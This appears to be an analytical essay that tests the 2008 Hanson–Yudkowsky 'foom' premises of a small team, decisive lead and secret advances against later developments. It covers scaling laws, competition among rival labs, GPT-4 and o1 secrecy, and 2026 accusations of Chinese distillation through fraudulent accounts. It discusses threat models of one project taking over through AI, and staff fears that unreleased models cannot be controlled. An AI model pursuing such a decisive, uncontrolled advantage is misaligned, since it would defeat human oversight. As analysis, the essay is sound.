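Christiano sees the small-team expectation as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. He wrote in 2022 that nine people taking over the world with AI looked, if anything, "even more improbable and crazy" than when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it. AI projects had billions of dollars in funding, and many companies had roughly equally good approaches and differed mostly in how much they were willing to bet. He said it was clear "which way the wind blows", but did not call the matter settled.

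He also expected that over the next five years the biggest models would still be the best, compute budgets and teams would keep growing, and gains from cleverness would keep shrinking. He was right about the models and the budgets. His prediction about cleverness has been less accurate, because reasoning models arrived in 2024 and progress then sped up.

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends the idea that a small team in a basement could build advanced AI, in nearly the form Yudkowsky gave it. Byrnes doesn't dispute the cost of language models, but he thinks they are the wrong kind of AI, and that their developers use vast amounts of compute and engineering to make up for a missing "simple(ish) core of intelligence." Like Yudkowsky, he cites the small size of the human genome and the short evolutionary gap between chimpanzees and people as evidence for such a core. He adds that the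 human cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks like one largely uniform learning algorithm, though nobody yet knows how that algorithm works.

Byrnes guesses that, once someone finds this algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what language models took in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² operations, which ten H100 chips could do in a little over three weeks for about $11,000, at a rental price of $2 an hour each. He expects the step from a method that looks irrelevant to superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By that estimate, a team of ten would need at most three years, and he thinks it would probably take less than two.

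A commenter who disagreed thought that a new kind of AI would first appear in a weak, inefficient form. If the first version needed a thousand times as much compute as the finished one, whoever had the largest cluster would get results from it first. The commenter expected someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter added that developers could combine the early version with language models, and that a simple core would not guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet they took many years to build.

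Byrnes replies to arguments of this kind that slow progress requires a bottleneck, something that lets a method do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what it would be. He adds that, once people understood the brain's algorithm in outline, they could draw on some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers for the details. The commenter suggests that the bottleneck is the effort of making the algorithm efficient, which seems more convincing. Language models had this problem throughout their development, and a programmer who knew in outline how a brain learns would still not know how to do it efficiently on a chip.

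The small-team premise failed as a forecast of how people would build today's capable general AI. The leading systems took thousands of people and billions of dollars, and smaller groups have followed behind. Byrnes's version remains untested because it concerns only AI that learns as a brain does, which nobody has built. It is also narrower than the original 2008 premise, which was about who would build powerful AI in general.

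### What would count against the version that remains

Byrnes says that language models will never reach superintelligence. He thinks, for example, that they can't found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If they did, much of his case would fail, and a small team that found a brain-like algorithm that needed little compute would no longer be competing only with developers whose progress had stalled.

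Byrnes's claim would also be weaker if language models discovered the new algorithm themselves. He answered the objection that someone would already have found it by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than a century despite a million-dollar prize. It was proved with AI in November 2026. This supports his point that hard ideas can take a long time to find, but it also makes it more likely that AI will find the next one. Thane Ruthenis argued in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that if language models can keep getting better at conceptually new mathematics, they may also be able to invent kinds of AI beyond deep learning. The companies with the best models and the most chips would then have a head start, and the small-team premise depends heavily on who makes the discovery. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, and says that even if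 he is wrong, he cares more about what happens after the discovery.

A new kind of AI might also differ less from current AI than he expects. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the advances that led to today's models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024, and raises the question of how new the next one would have to be. If it is no bigger a change than reasoning models were, the large developers could adopt it just as quickly.

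SSI may provide an early test. Sutskever says its research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. If SSI builds a powerful AI that needs tens of thousands of chips, Yudkowsky will have been right about team size, but Byrnes wrong about compute. If a handful of chips is enough, Byrnes will have been right about both.

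In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new kind of AI would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", so its absence in 2026 is not evidence against him. He also expects the method to look like an obscure research niche until two years or less before superintelligence, so a lack of visible progress is very weak evidence. The clearest evidence against him would be researchers getting a brain-like algorithm to do useful intellectual work, then trying for years, with a data centre's worth of chips, to bring it up to human level.

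## How predictable returns to scale drew in well-funded rivals

The method behind today's leading models is expensive, but its outline has been public since January 2020, when a team at OpenAI published a formula for how much a language model improves as its developer uses more compute. In 2008 Hanson had asked what could persuade an investor that UberTool, his imaginary self-improving company, had even a tiny chance of working. The formula is a good answer because it lets investors estimate how much performance their money will buy, but investors in rival companies can use it too.

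### The scaling law of 2020

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of L represents about the same uncertainty as a choice among e^L equally likely tokens, so a loss of 1.8 corresponds to a choice among about six.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when a developer divides its compute well between a bigger network and more text, the loss follows a power law:

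L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3,500 petaflop-days, so the formula gives a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,500)^0.05 ≈ 1.77. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the first would bring it to 1.58. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening at the largest sizes they tried, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

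Each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). These quickly diminishing returns help anyone chasing the leader. By the formula, a rival with half the leader's compute has a loss only 3.5% higher, and a rival with a tenth of it has a loss 12% higher. But small differences in loss can matter a great deal. The formula puts GPT-4's loss at 1.43, only 19% below GPT-3's, yet GPT-4 was far more useful.

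Kaplan and colleagues also found that varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A newcomer therefore didn't need to copy OpenAI's design exactly.

### The correction of 2022

The 2020 paper also recommended that, given ten times the compute, developers train a network 5.5 times bigger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that this was wrong. They concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

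They traced the error partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short training runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run and read off the loss partway through. A model stopped partway through a long schedule does worse than one trained for the same number of steps on a schedule of that length, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

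Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned how precisely they had estimated these constants. But two of their three methods did not depend on the formula, and both gave nearly equal growth.

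DeepMind then tested the advice to train smaller models on more data. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. DeepMind published the method, so a newcomer could spend its first large budget more efficiently than the pioneers had.

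### What an outsider could work out

Suppose an investor in late 2022 had both papers and a price for chips. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the later rent of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and assume that the chip achieves a third of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each dollar then buys 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2020 formula gives these results:

| Spent on the training run | Operations | Predicted loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
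|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.77 | 5.9 |
| $5 million | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.58 | 4.8 |
| $50 million | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| $500 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 | 3.5 |

The last rows are probably too optimistic, because the 2020 formula has no floor like E. But the price per operation is realistic. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek put the cost of its official run at $5.6 million.

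An investor can use the 2022 paper to work out what to build. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, so the total is about 120N². A budget of $50 million buys about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model with about 500 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens of text. A developer who scaled up GPT-3 following the 2020 advice would have spent the same budget on a model with over 5 trillion parameters, trained on only about 1 trillion tokens.

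The investor can also check the prediction cheaply. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. A newcomer can train small models first too, and if their performance doesn't follow the predicted trend, it has spent only a small part of its budget.

Secret insights don't offer investors the predictable returns that scale does. An outsider doesn't know that the insight exists, what it would cost to find, or whether twice the money would find it sooner. Even after seeing the product, a rival knows only that something works. Early backers of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had little to go on except Ilya Sutskever's reputation, whereas someone backing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could estimate from published papers how many chips it would take to reach GPT-4's level.

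### Rivals before ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in mid-2020. Rival models of similar size followed within two years. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, in August 2021. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a 530-billion-parameter model in October. In December, DeepMind described Gopher, and Baidu announced a 260-billion-parameter model in China. Google published its 137-billion-parameter LaMDA in January 2022.

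Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this growth in size to the 2020 paper. The rivals also copied its mistake of using too little training data for the size of the model. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the Microsoft and Nvidia model trained on 270 billion, although it was three times GPT-3's size. Developers who had worked out the best balance of size and data independently would probably not have made the same mistake. Some may have copied GPT-3 rather than the paper's formula, but GPT-3 followed the paper's advice too.

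Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei all worked on the 2020 paper and were among Anthropic's founders in 2021. The company raised $124 million that May and $580 million in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release.

### Rivals after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's recipe. Moonshot, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI were all founded between March and July. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, was a lead author of the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which corrected earlier scaling laws. In June, investors gave Mistral €105 million when it was only weeks old and had no product.

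The table compares a model from each of the four newcomers with GPT-4. The compute estimates and index scores come from Epoch AI, in the edition of its index from around the end of 2025.

| Developer | Early funding | Model | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek | Its parent, a hedge fund | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
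| xAI | $6 billion in May 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Mistral | €105 million in June 2023 | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | Unknown | 135 |
| Moonshot | Over $1 billion in February 2024 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

All four passed GPT-4 within about two and a half years of starting up, but not all of them did it by following OpenAI's scaling curve. Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same. R1 was a reasoning model and this version of Grok 3 was not, but even the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 of March 2025 came within about two points of Grok 3 with a hundredth of the compute. The power law predicts how much one developer gains by scaling up the same method, but it is little help in comparing developers who use different methods. Investors who judged companies by compute alone would therefore have underrated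 DeepSeek.

By March 2026 the field was crowded. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. In early 2023 OpenAI was far ahead of Google, by 1,322 to 1,117. Three years later Anthropic had 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral were all above 1,400. Meta had fallen back to 1,335, but released the much stronger Muse Spark in April.

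Companies kept releasing new open-weight models. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI puts corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, up from $253 billion in 2024. That total includes mergers, share offerings and $344.7 billion of private investment, about half of which went to generative AI companies. Twenty-eight funding rounds exceeded $1 billion, compared with 15 in 2024. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September.

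The large technology companies spend even more on buildings and equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. The analyst firm TrendForce also includes Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

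Much of this spending has little to do with training a better model. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and many of the chips are used to answer customers' requests. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 1 June 2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

### The curve, ChatGPT, or chips and staff

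Factors other than the scaling law could also explain why these rivals entered. ChatGPT's success gave companies an obvious commercial reason, and anyone with enough money could buy chips and hire trained researchers, whatever their motive.

Researchers knew of the scaling regularity earlier, which is some evidence against the scaling law as the cause of rivals' investment. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, by Joel Hestness and colleagues, then at Baidu. No rush of investment followed the 2017 paper. Companies could not sell a lower loss by itself, and nobody had yet shown what a model with a much lower loss could do.

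GPT-3 supplied part of that evidence. An investor could use the formula to predict a model's loss, but its abilities remained hard to predict until it was finished. In 2021 a panel of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be about 57% in June 2022 and 63% a year later. Chinchilla beat both figures in March 2022.

The timing of the investment favours ChatGPT as the explanation. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold AI chips surged in 2023 and has since grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. Stanford's 2024 index found that private investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but total corporate investment in AI fell that year from $253 billion to $201 billion. ChatGPT seems at first to have redirected money that investors were already putting into AI, and the total did not pass its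 2021 peak of $361 billion until 2025.

Rivals including Anthropic and the five groups that built models on GPT-3's scale entered before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot have drawn them in. Most were large companies with research laboratories, and Anthropic's founders had helped measure the returns to scale. Without ChatGPT, there would probably still have been several developers, but with much smaller budgets.

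Chips and staff help explain who could enter. Anyone can now rent computing power, even from a competitor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic among the users of the world's largest AI data centre, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Experienced staff mattered too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the scaling law, because people like Kaplan and Mensch brought their knowledge of it with them. Chinese developers entered despite American limits on chip exports, so unrestricted access to the best chips was evidently not essential.

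Most plausibly, ChatGPT made investors want to enter on a vast scale, and they used the published scaling laws to decide what to buy. If ChatGPT had depended on an unpublished trick, its success would have given rivals the same motive but no published basis for a budget. Nobody can check this, but some rivals copied GPT-3's amount of training text before there was any such commercial success, which is good evidence that the published recipe had an influence of its own.

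### Rising costs and a thinner field

Predictable returns to scale attract rivals but later drive some of them out. If more compute reliably improves performance, developers with money will keep buying it, and those without will fall behind. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, with sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta each holding the record at some point. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and cost $35.8 billion. The $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in July 2025 would cover less than 6% of that cost.

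Stanford HAI counts 119 notable AI models released in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Companies made 87 of the 95, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were involved in up to 42. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand and keeps adding to it, so the 2025 count may be too low, but the fall since 2023 is large enough that it is probably real.

Some entrants have already left. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. In October 2026 only three developers were at the very front (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), with perhaps half a dozen others some months behind.

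China is an example of how wide the gap in resources can become. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill it. Their central estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% of Colossus 2, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

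The Chinese site also provides less computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with about $32,000 at Colossus 2. Chinese and American developers can use the same scaling law, but those using Huawei's chips can scale up much less for each dollar. Huawei can't easily make up the difference in volume either. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

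How much this matters depends on the size of the training run. If its chips achieved a third of their top speed, Horinger could repeat the run for Kimi K2 Thinking in about two days. Repeating the run for Grok 4, which Epoch AI tentatively estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would occupy the whole site for about seven months. Colossus 2 could do it in about two weeks. A Chinese developer therefore has enough compute to follow closely with efficient methods, but would struggle to lead by scale alone.

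Forkast describes a DeepSeek project to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. With chips as power-efficient as Horinger's, it would have a little over 40% of Colossus 2's present capacity. Newer chips would raise that figure, but Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow by more than 60% by early 2027.

Rising costs have so far reduced the leading developers to a few companies, but not to one. Three developers with similar budgets can stay about level for a long time because, under the scaling law, a moderately larger training run improves a model only slightly. One developer would pull away through scaling only if it could outspend the others many times over, or if they ran out of money first.

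### A path that rivals could see

The third premise is that a project's advances stay inside it because it keeps them secret or because rivals can't use them. Rivals saw the promise of scaling in time to pursue it, although the 2008 forecast assumed they would not. OpenAI published the scaling law, and it worked for anyone who trained a transformer, whereas Yudkowsky had expected an improvement to one project's program to be of little use to another. This part of the premise is refuted as a description of how developers reached today's AI.

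The premise remains untested for a path that nobody publishes. OpenAI chose to publish its findings, but the leading developers now reveal much less. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. A newcomer can still read the formulas of 2020 and 2022, but those cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

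Large spending is harder to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity from images that anyone can buy, and rivals can use such images to learn roughly how much their competitors are building. The images would not reveal a project whose method needed only a few racks of chips.

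## The premise that a project could keep its advances to itself

The premise that a project could keep its advances to itself combines two claims, that rivals' AI systems would be too different to use those advances and that the project could keep them secret. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote far more about the differences between systems, which would have protected a lead even if the project had published everything it knew. Today's leading developers all build similar systems, so only secrecy can keep one developer's advances from the others.

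### Whether AI systems would be too different to share

In early December 2008, in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky asked whether a programmer could buy a standard database of learned knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Nobody sold one. A chess program could use a database of old games, but that was raw material, not what another program had learned from the games. He imagined two AIs seeing an apple for the first time. Each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He expected this even if both AIs ran the same code.

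He thought improvements to the code would be just as hard to transfer, because an AI could change its own program far more easily than it could sell the change to another AI with a different program. He allowed that AIs built by the same programmers to the same design might share knowledge with a fair amount of work, and that a major insight, such as a new general algorithm, might be worth selling. But he observed that only a few algorithms ever came into general use.

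He also argued that an AI that could understand another system's improvement and adapt it to itself would already be able to do AI theory. He expected AIs of that ability to start the takeoff, so many of them could be trading improvements only if the takeoff had somehow not started yet.

Hanson replied three days later that almost every technology begins in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then converges. His examples of abandoned styles included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. As people find out what works, the popular approach gets locked in, and firms then compete on small variations of it. He thought AI designs in 2008 were so varied because their inventors were visionaries, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share code. He wrote that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can build on one another's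 improvements.

Designs did converge, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a clear win on this point, because nearly the whole field settled on neural networks and, to a great degree, on the transformer. A better way to build transformers can improve programs that recognise speech, write text or label images. Developers routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another. They can also combine two image generators by averaging their weights, if both are modified versions of the same original.

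Yudkowsky was right about some of the details. Averaging weights works for networks with a common ancestor, which is close to the exception he allowed. Two networks trained separately from different random starting points usually can't be averaged, and each represents the concept of an apple in its own way. He also expected cheap computing to encourage developers to share data and repeat the learning, and most developers do train each new model from scratch on much the same public text. But this hardly protects a lead, because a rival with similar data and a similar method gets a similar model without needing the leader's weights.

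His timing argument overlooked that an engineer can read about a new method and rewrite it for another company's system, so improvements spread between AIs that have no understanding of AI theory. He also didn't foresee that AI systems would share ordinary writing as a common language. A model trained on another model's written answers picks up some of the other's skill, however different the two are inside.

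Yudkowsky concluded that improvements would "definitely stay put" if the takeoff happened in a world like that of 2008, where every project had a completely different architecture. Within a decade or so, that was no longer the case. The expectation that designs would stay too varied for sharing has therefore proved wrong for the systems people have built so far. It could become true again if an AI redesigned itself so thoroughly that its improvements no longer worked in other projects' transformers, but no AI has done this.

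### GPT-4 and the unpublished recipe

In the same 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that competitors are more likely to share what they know when they expect smooth, gradual rewards, and less likely when they think they are racing for a Holy Grail. OpenAI later disclosed less about its models, which is consistent with this suggestion. In 2020 it published GPT-3's size, the mixture of its training text and the compute it took. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the new model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

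OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. A rival therefore knew what kind of system to build, and could get a rough idea of the cost from the published scaling laws.

Outsiders quickly made guesses about GPT-4's design. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) appeared in the same month as the model. The researchers had already been studying Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that turned out to run on GPT-4. They calculated that, under the published scaling laws, a single network of the size they had in mind would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of text, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. They thought this implausible and guessed that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token.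 Google had already published such a design, and press reports that summer described GPT-4 in the same way.

GPT-4 kept the top score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, so secrecy can't have delayed the best rival by more than that, counting from release, and probably delayed it by much less. GPT-3 provides a rough comparison, because rivals took about a year to produce models of its size even though OpenAI had described it in detail. A company that knows the method still has to raise money, get chips, assemble data and train the model.

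The comparison is imperfect because rivals had much more money in 2023 than in 2020, which should have shortened the wait, so an equal delay could hide a real effect of secrecy. But they also had to beat GPT-4's performance, which is harder than matching GPT-3's size. It seems reasonable to guess that withholding the details delayed rivals by a few months.

### o1 and the hidden reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The model generated a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and competitors could have used this reasoning as training material. OpenAI showed users only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But it disclosed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, and that performance kept improving with more of this training and more computing time per answer.

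The Chinese company DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model online by 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released its o1 preview. It released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after the full o1. R1 came with open weights and a paper on the method. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1.

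DeepSeek gave its existing language model, V3, problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. The model developed long chains of reasoning during this training, without being given examples of them at the outset. Concealing o1's reasoning therefore protected little, because rivals who knew that reinforcement learning on checkable problems worked could get a model to produce reasoning of its own. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method in the same week as R1.

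The answers alone were also useful. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with another OpenAI model and making 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. The researchers reported that the resulting model beat the o1 preview on the same mathematics competition, but warned that relying too much on such copying could stifle original work.

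OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers may have made V3 a better starting point, but they could hardly have supplied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI published only a few examples of it.

Secrecy before the release probably gained OpenAI more time than secrecy afterwards. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q\* as a possible breakthrough. In July 2024 it reported that the company had renamed the project Strawberry, the name the press then used for the work that became o1. OpenAI was therefore working on the idea at least ten months before it had a product, and R1 came 14 months after the first report. Rivals were presumably working on similar ideas for some of that time, so 14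 months is again an upper limit on the time secrecy gained.

### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which here means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the agencies dated the practice to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They wrote that the companies sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

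American developers had made similar accusations in February. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a House committee describes an OpenAI memo from the same month that accused Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Mahmood adds that the companies use the copied data to build near-frontier models without paying for costly innovation.

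China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The four named above did not immediately respond to a request for comment. AsiaOne reports that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had promised nothing specific. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful method, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to unauthorised access and breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

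The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and neither has published a measurement. One American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures cover campaigns against Claude and don't show how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

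The scale of the copying suggests that it helps mainly in the later stages of training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A company would still need the chips and text to build a capable model before copied answers would be of much use. A small amount of well-chosen material can help a lot at that stage, as the work with o1's 5,000 answers showed.

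The scores on Epoch AI's index fit Washington's account only in part. Measured in months, the Chinese lag halved after May 2024, but the gap in capability hardly shrank, so there was little narrowing for distillation to explain. A defender of Washington's account could reply that Chinese developers had far fewer chips, so without help they would have fallen further behind a frontier advancing nearly twice as fast as before. This is plausible, but better engineering would also explain how they kept up.

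American developers kept their weights and most of their methods secret throughout this period, and Chinese models were on average seven months behind. Part of that lag comes from the shortage of chips, so secrecy accounts for less than seven months. It is unknown how much longer the lag would have been if nobody had been able to train on the American models' answers.

Distillation limits how far Chinese companies can fall behind, but it doesn't limit what they can discover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that they "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. A company that learned only from its rivals' outputs would always have to wait for the next release. But Chinese companies also do their own research, and the Shanghai researchers' model beat its teacher on one kind of test.

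### Whether anyone tried full secrecy

In all these cases the developer hid how it made a model but sold access to it. Companies that do this have not tested the plan of Hanson's UberTool, which was to keep its main improvements to itself.

Developers had commercial reasons not to keep their advances to themselves. A developer needs revenue, or investors who expect it, to pay for the next training run, and customers won't pay for a model they can't use. SSI, which has nothing on sale, is the exception.

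The leading companies have held models back for limited periods. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later, after Microsoft had begun using it in Bing. Anthropic kept models of Claude Mythos Preview's class from the public for about two months, but this gave it no lead over OpenAI in general ability, because GPT-5.5 Pro was already level with Claude Fable 5 when Fable 5 came out. Withholding a model slows companies that would have learned from its outputs, but it doesn't stop a rival that is reaching the same point independently.

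Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are now discussing longer delays. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are arguing over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. One suggestion is to keep the strongest models internal and give outsiders products for business, science and mathematics.

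The staff's reason is that they doubt anyone can control the models well enough to release them safely. Neither company has announced such a policy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But competitors can't use a withheld model, whether the company withholds it for safety or for profit.

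Anthropic has also begun to treat its research progress itself as a secret. It gave METR access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

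The redactions are evidence that Anthropic believes its rivals would benefit from what it knows, but they are weaker evidence of a hidden lead. In late October the three leading companies' public models were within about two months of one another. This could be because each company has secrets of about the same value, or because Anthropic's secrets haven't yet improved a model that outsiders can test. A company may also overrate its own secrets, and it has little to lose by redacting too much.

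Even so, withholding models for longer could change the race considerably. At the frontier's recent pace, a developer that kept each model internal for six months would always be using one nearly eight points better than the one it sold, about the gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. Companies that depend on copying its outputs would fall six months further behind. A rival at the same level would lose nothing directly, and would gain customers if it kept selling its own best model.

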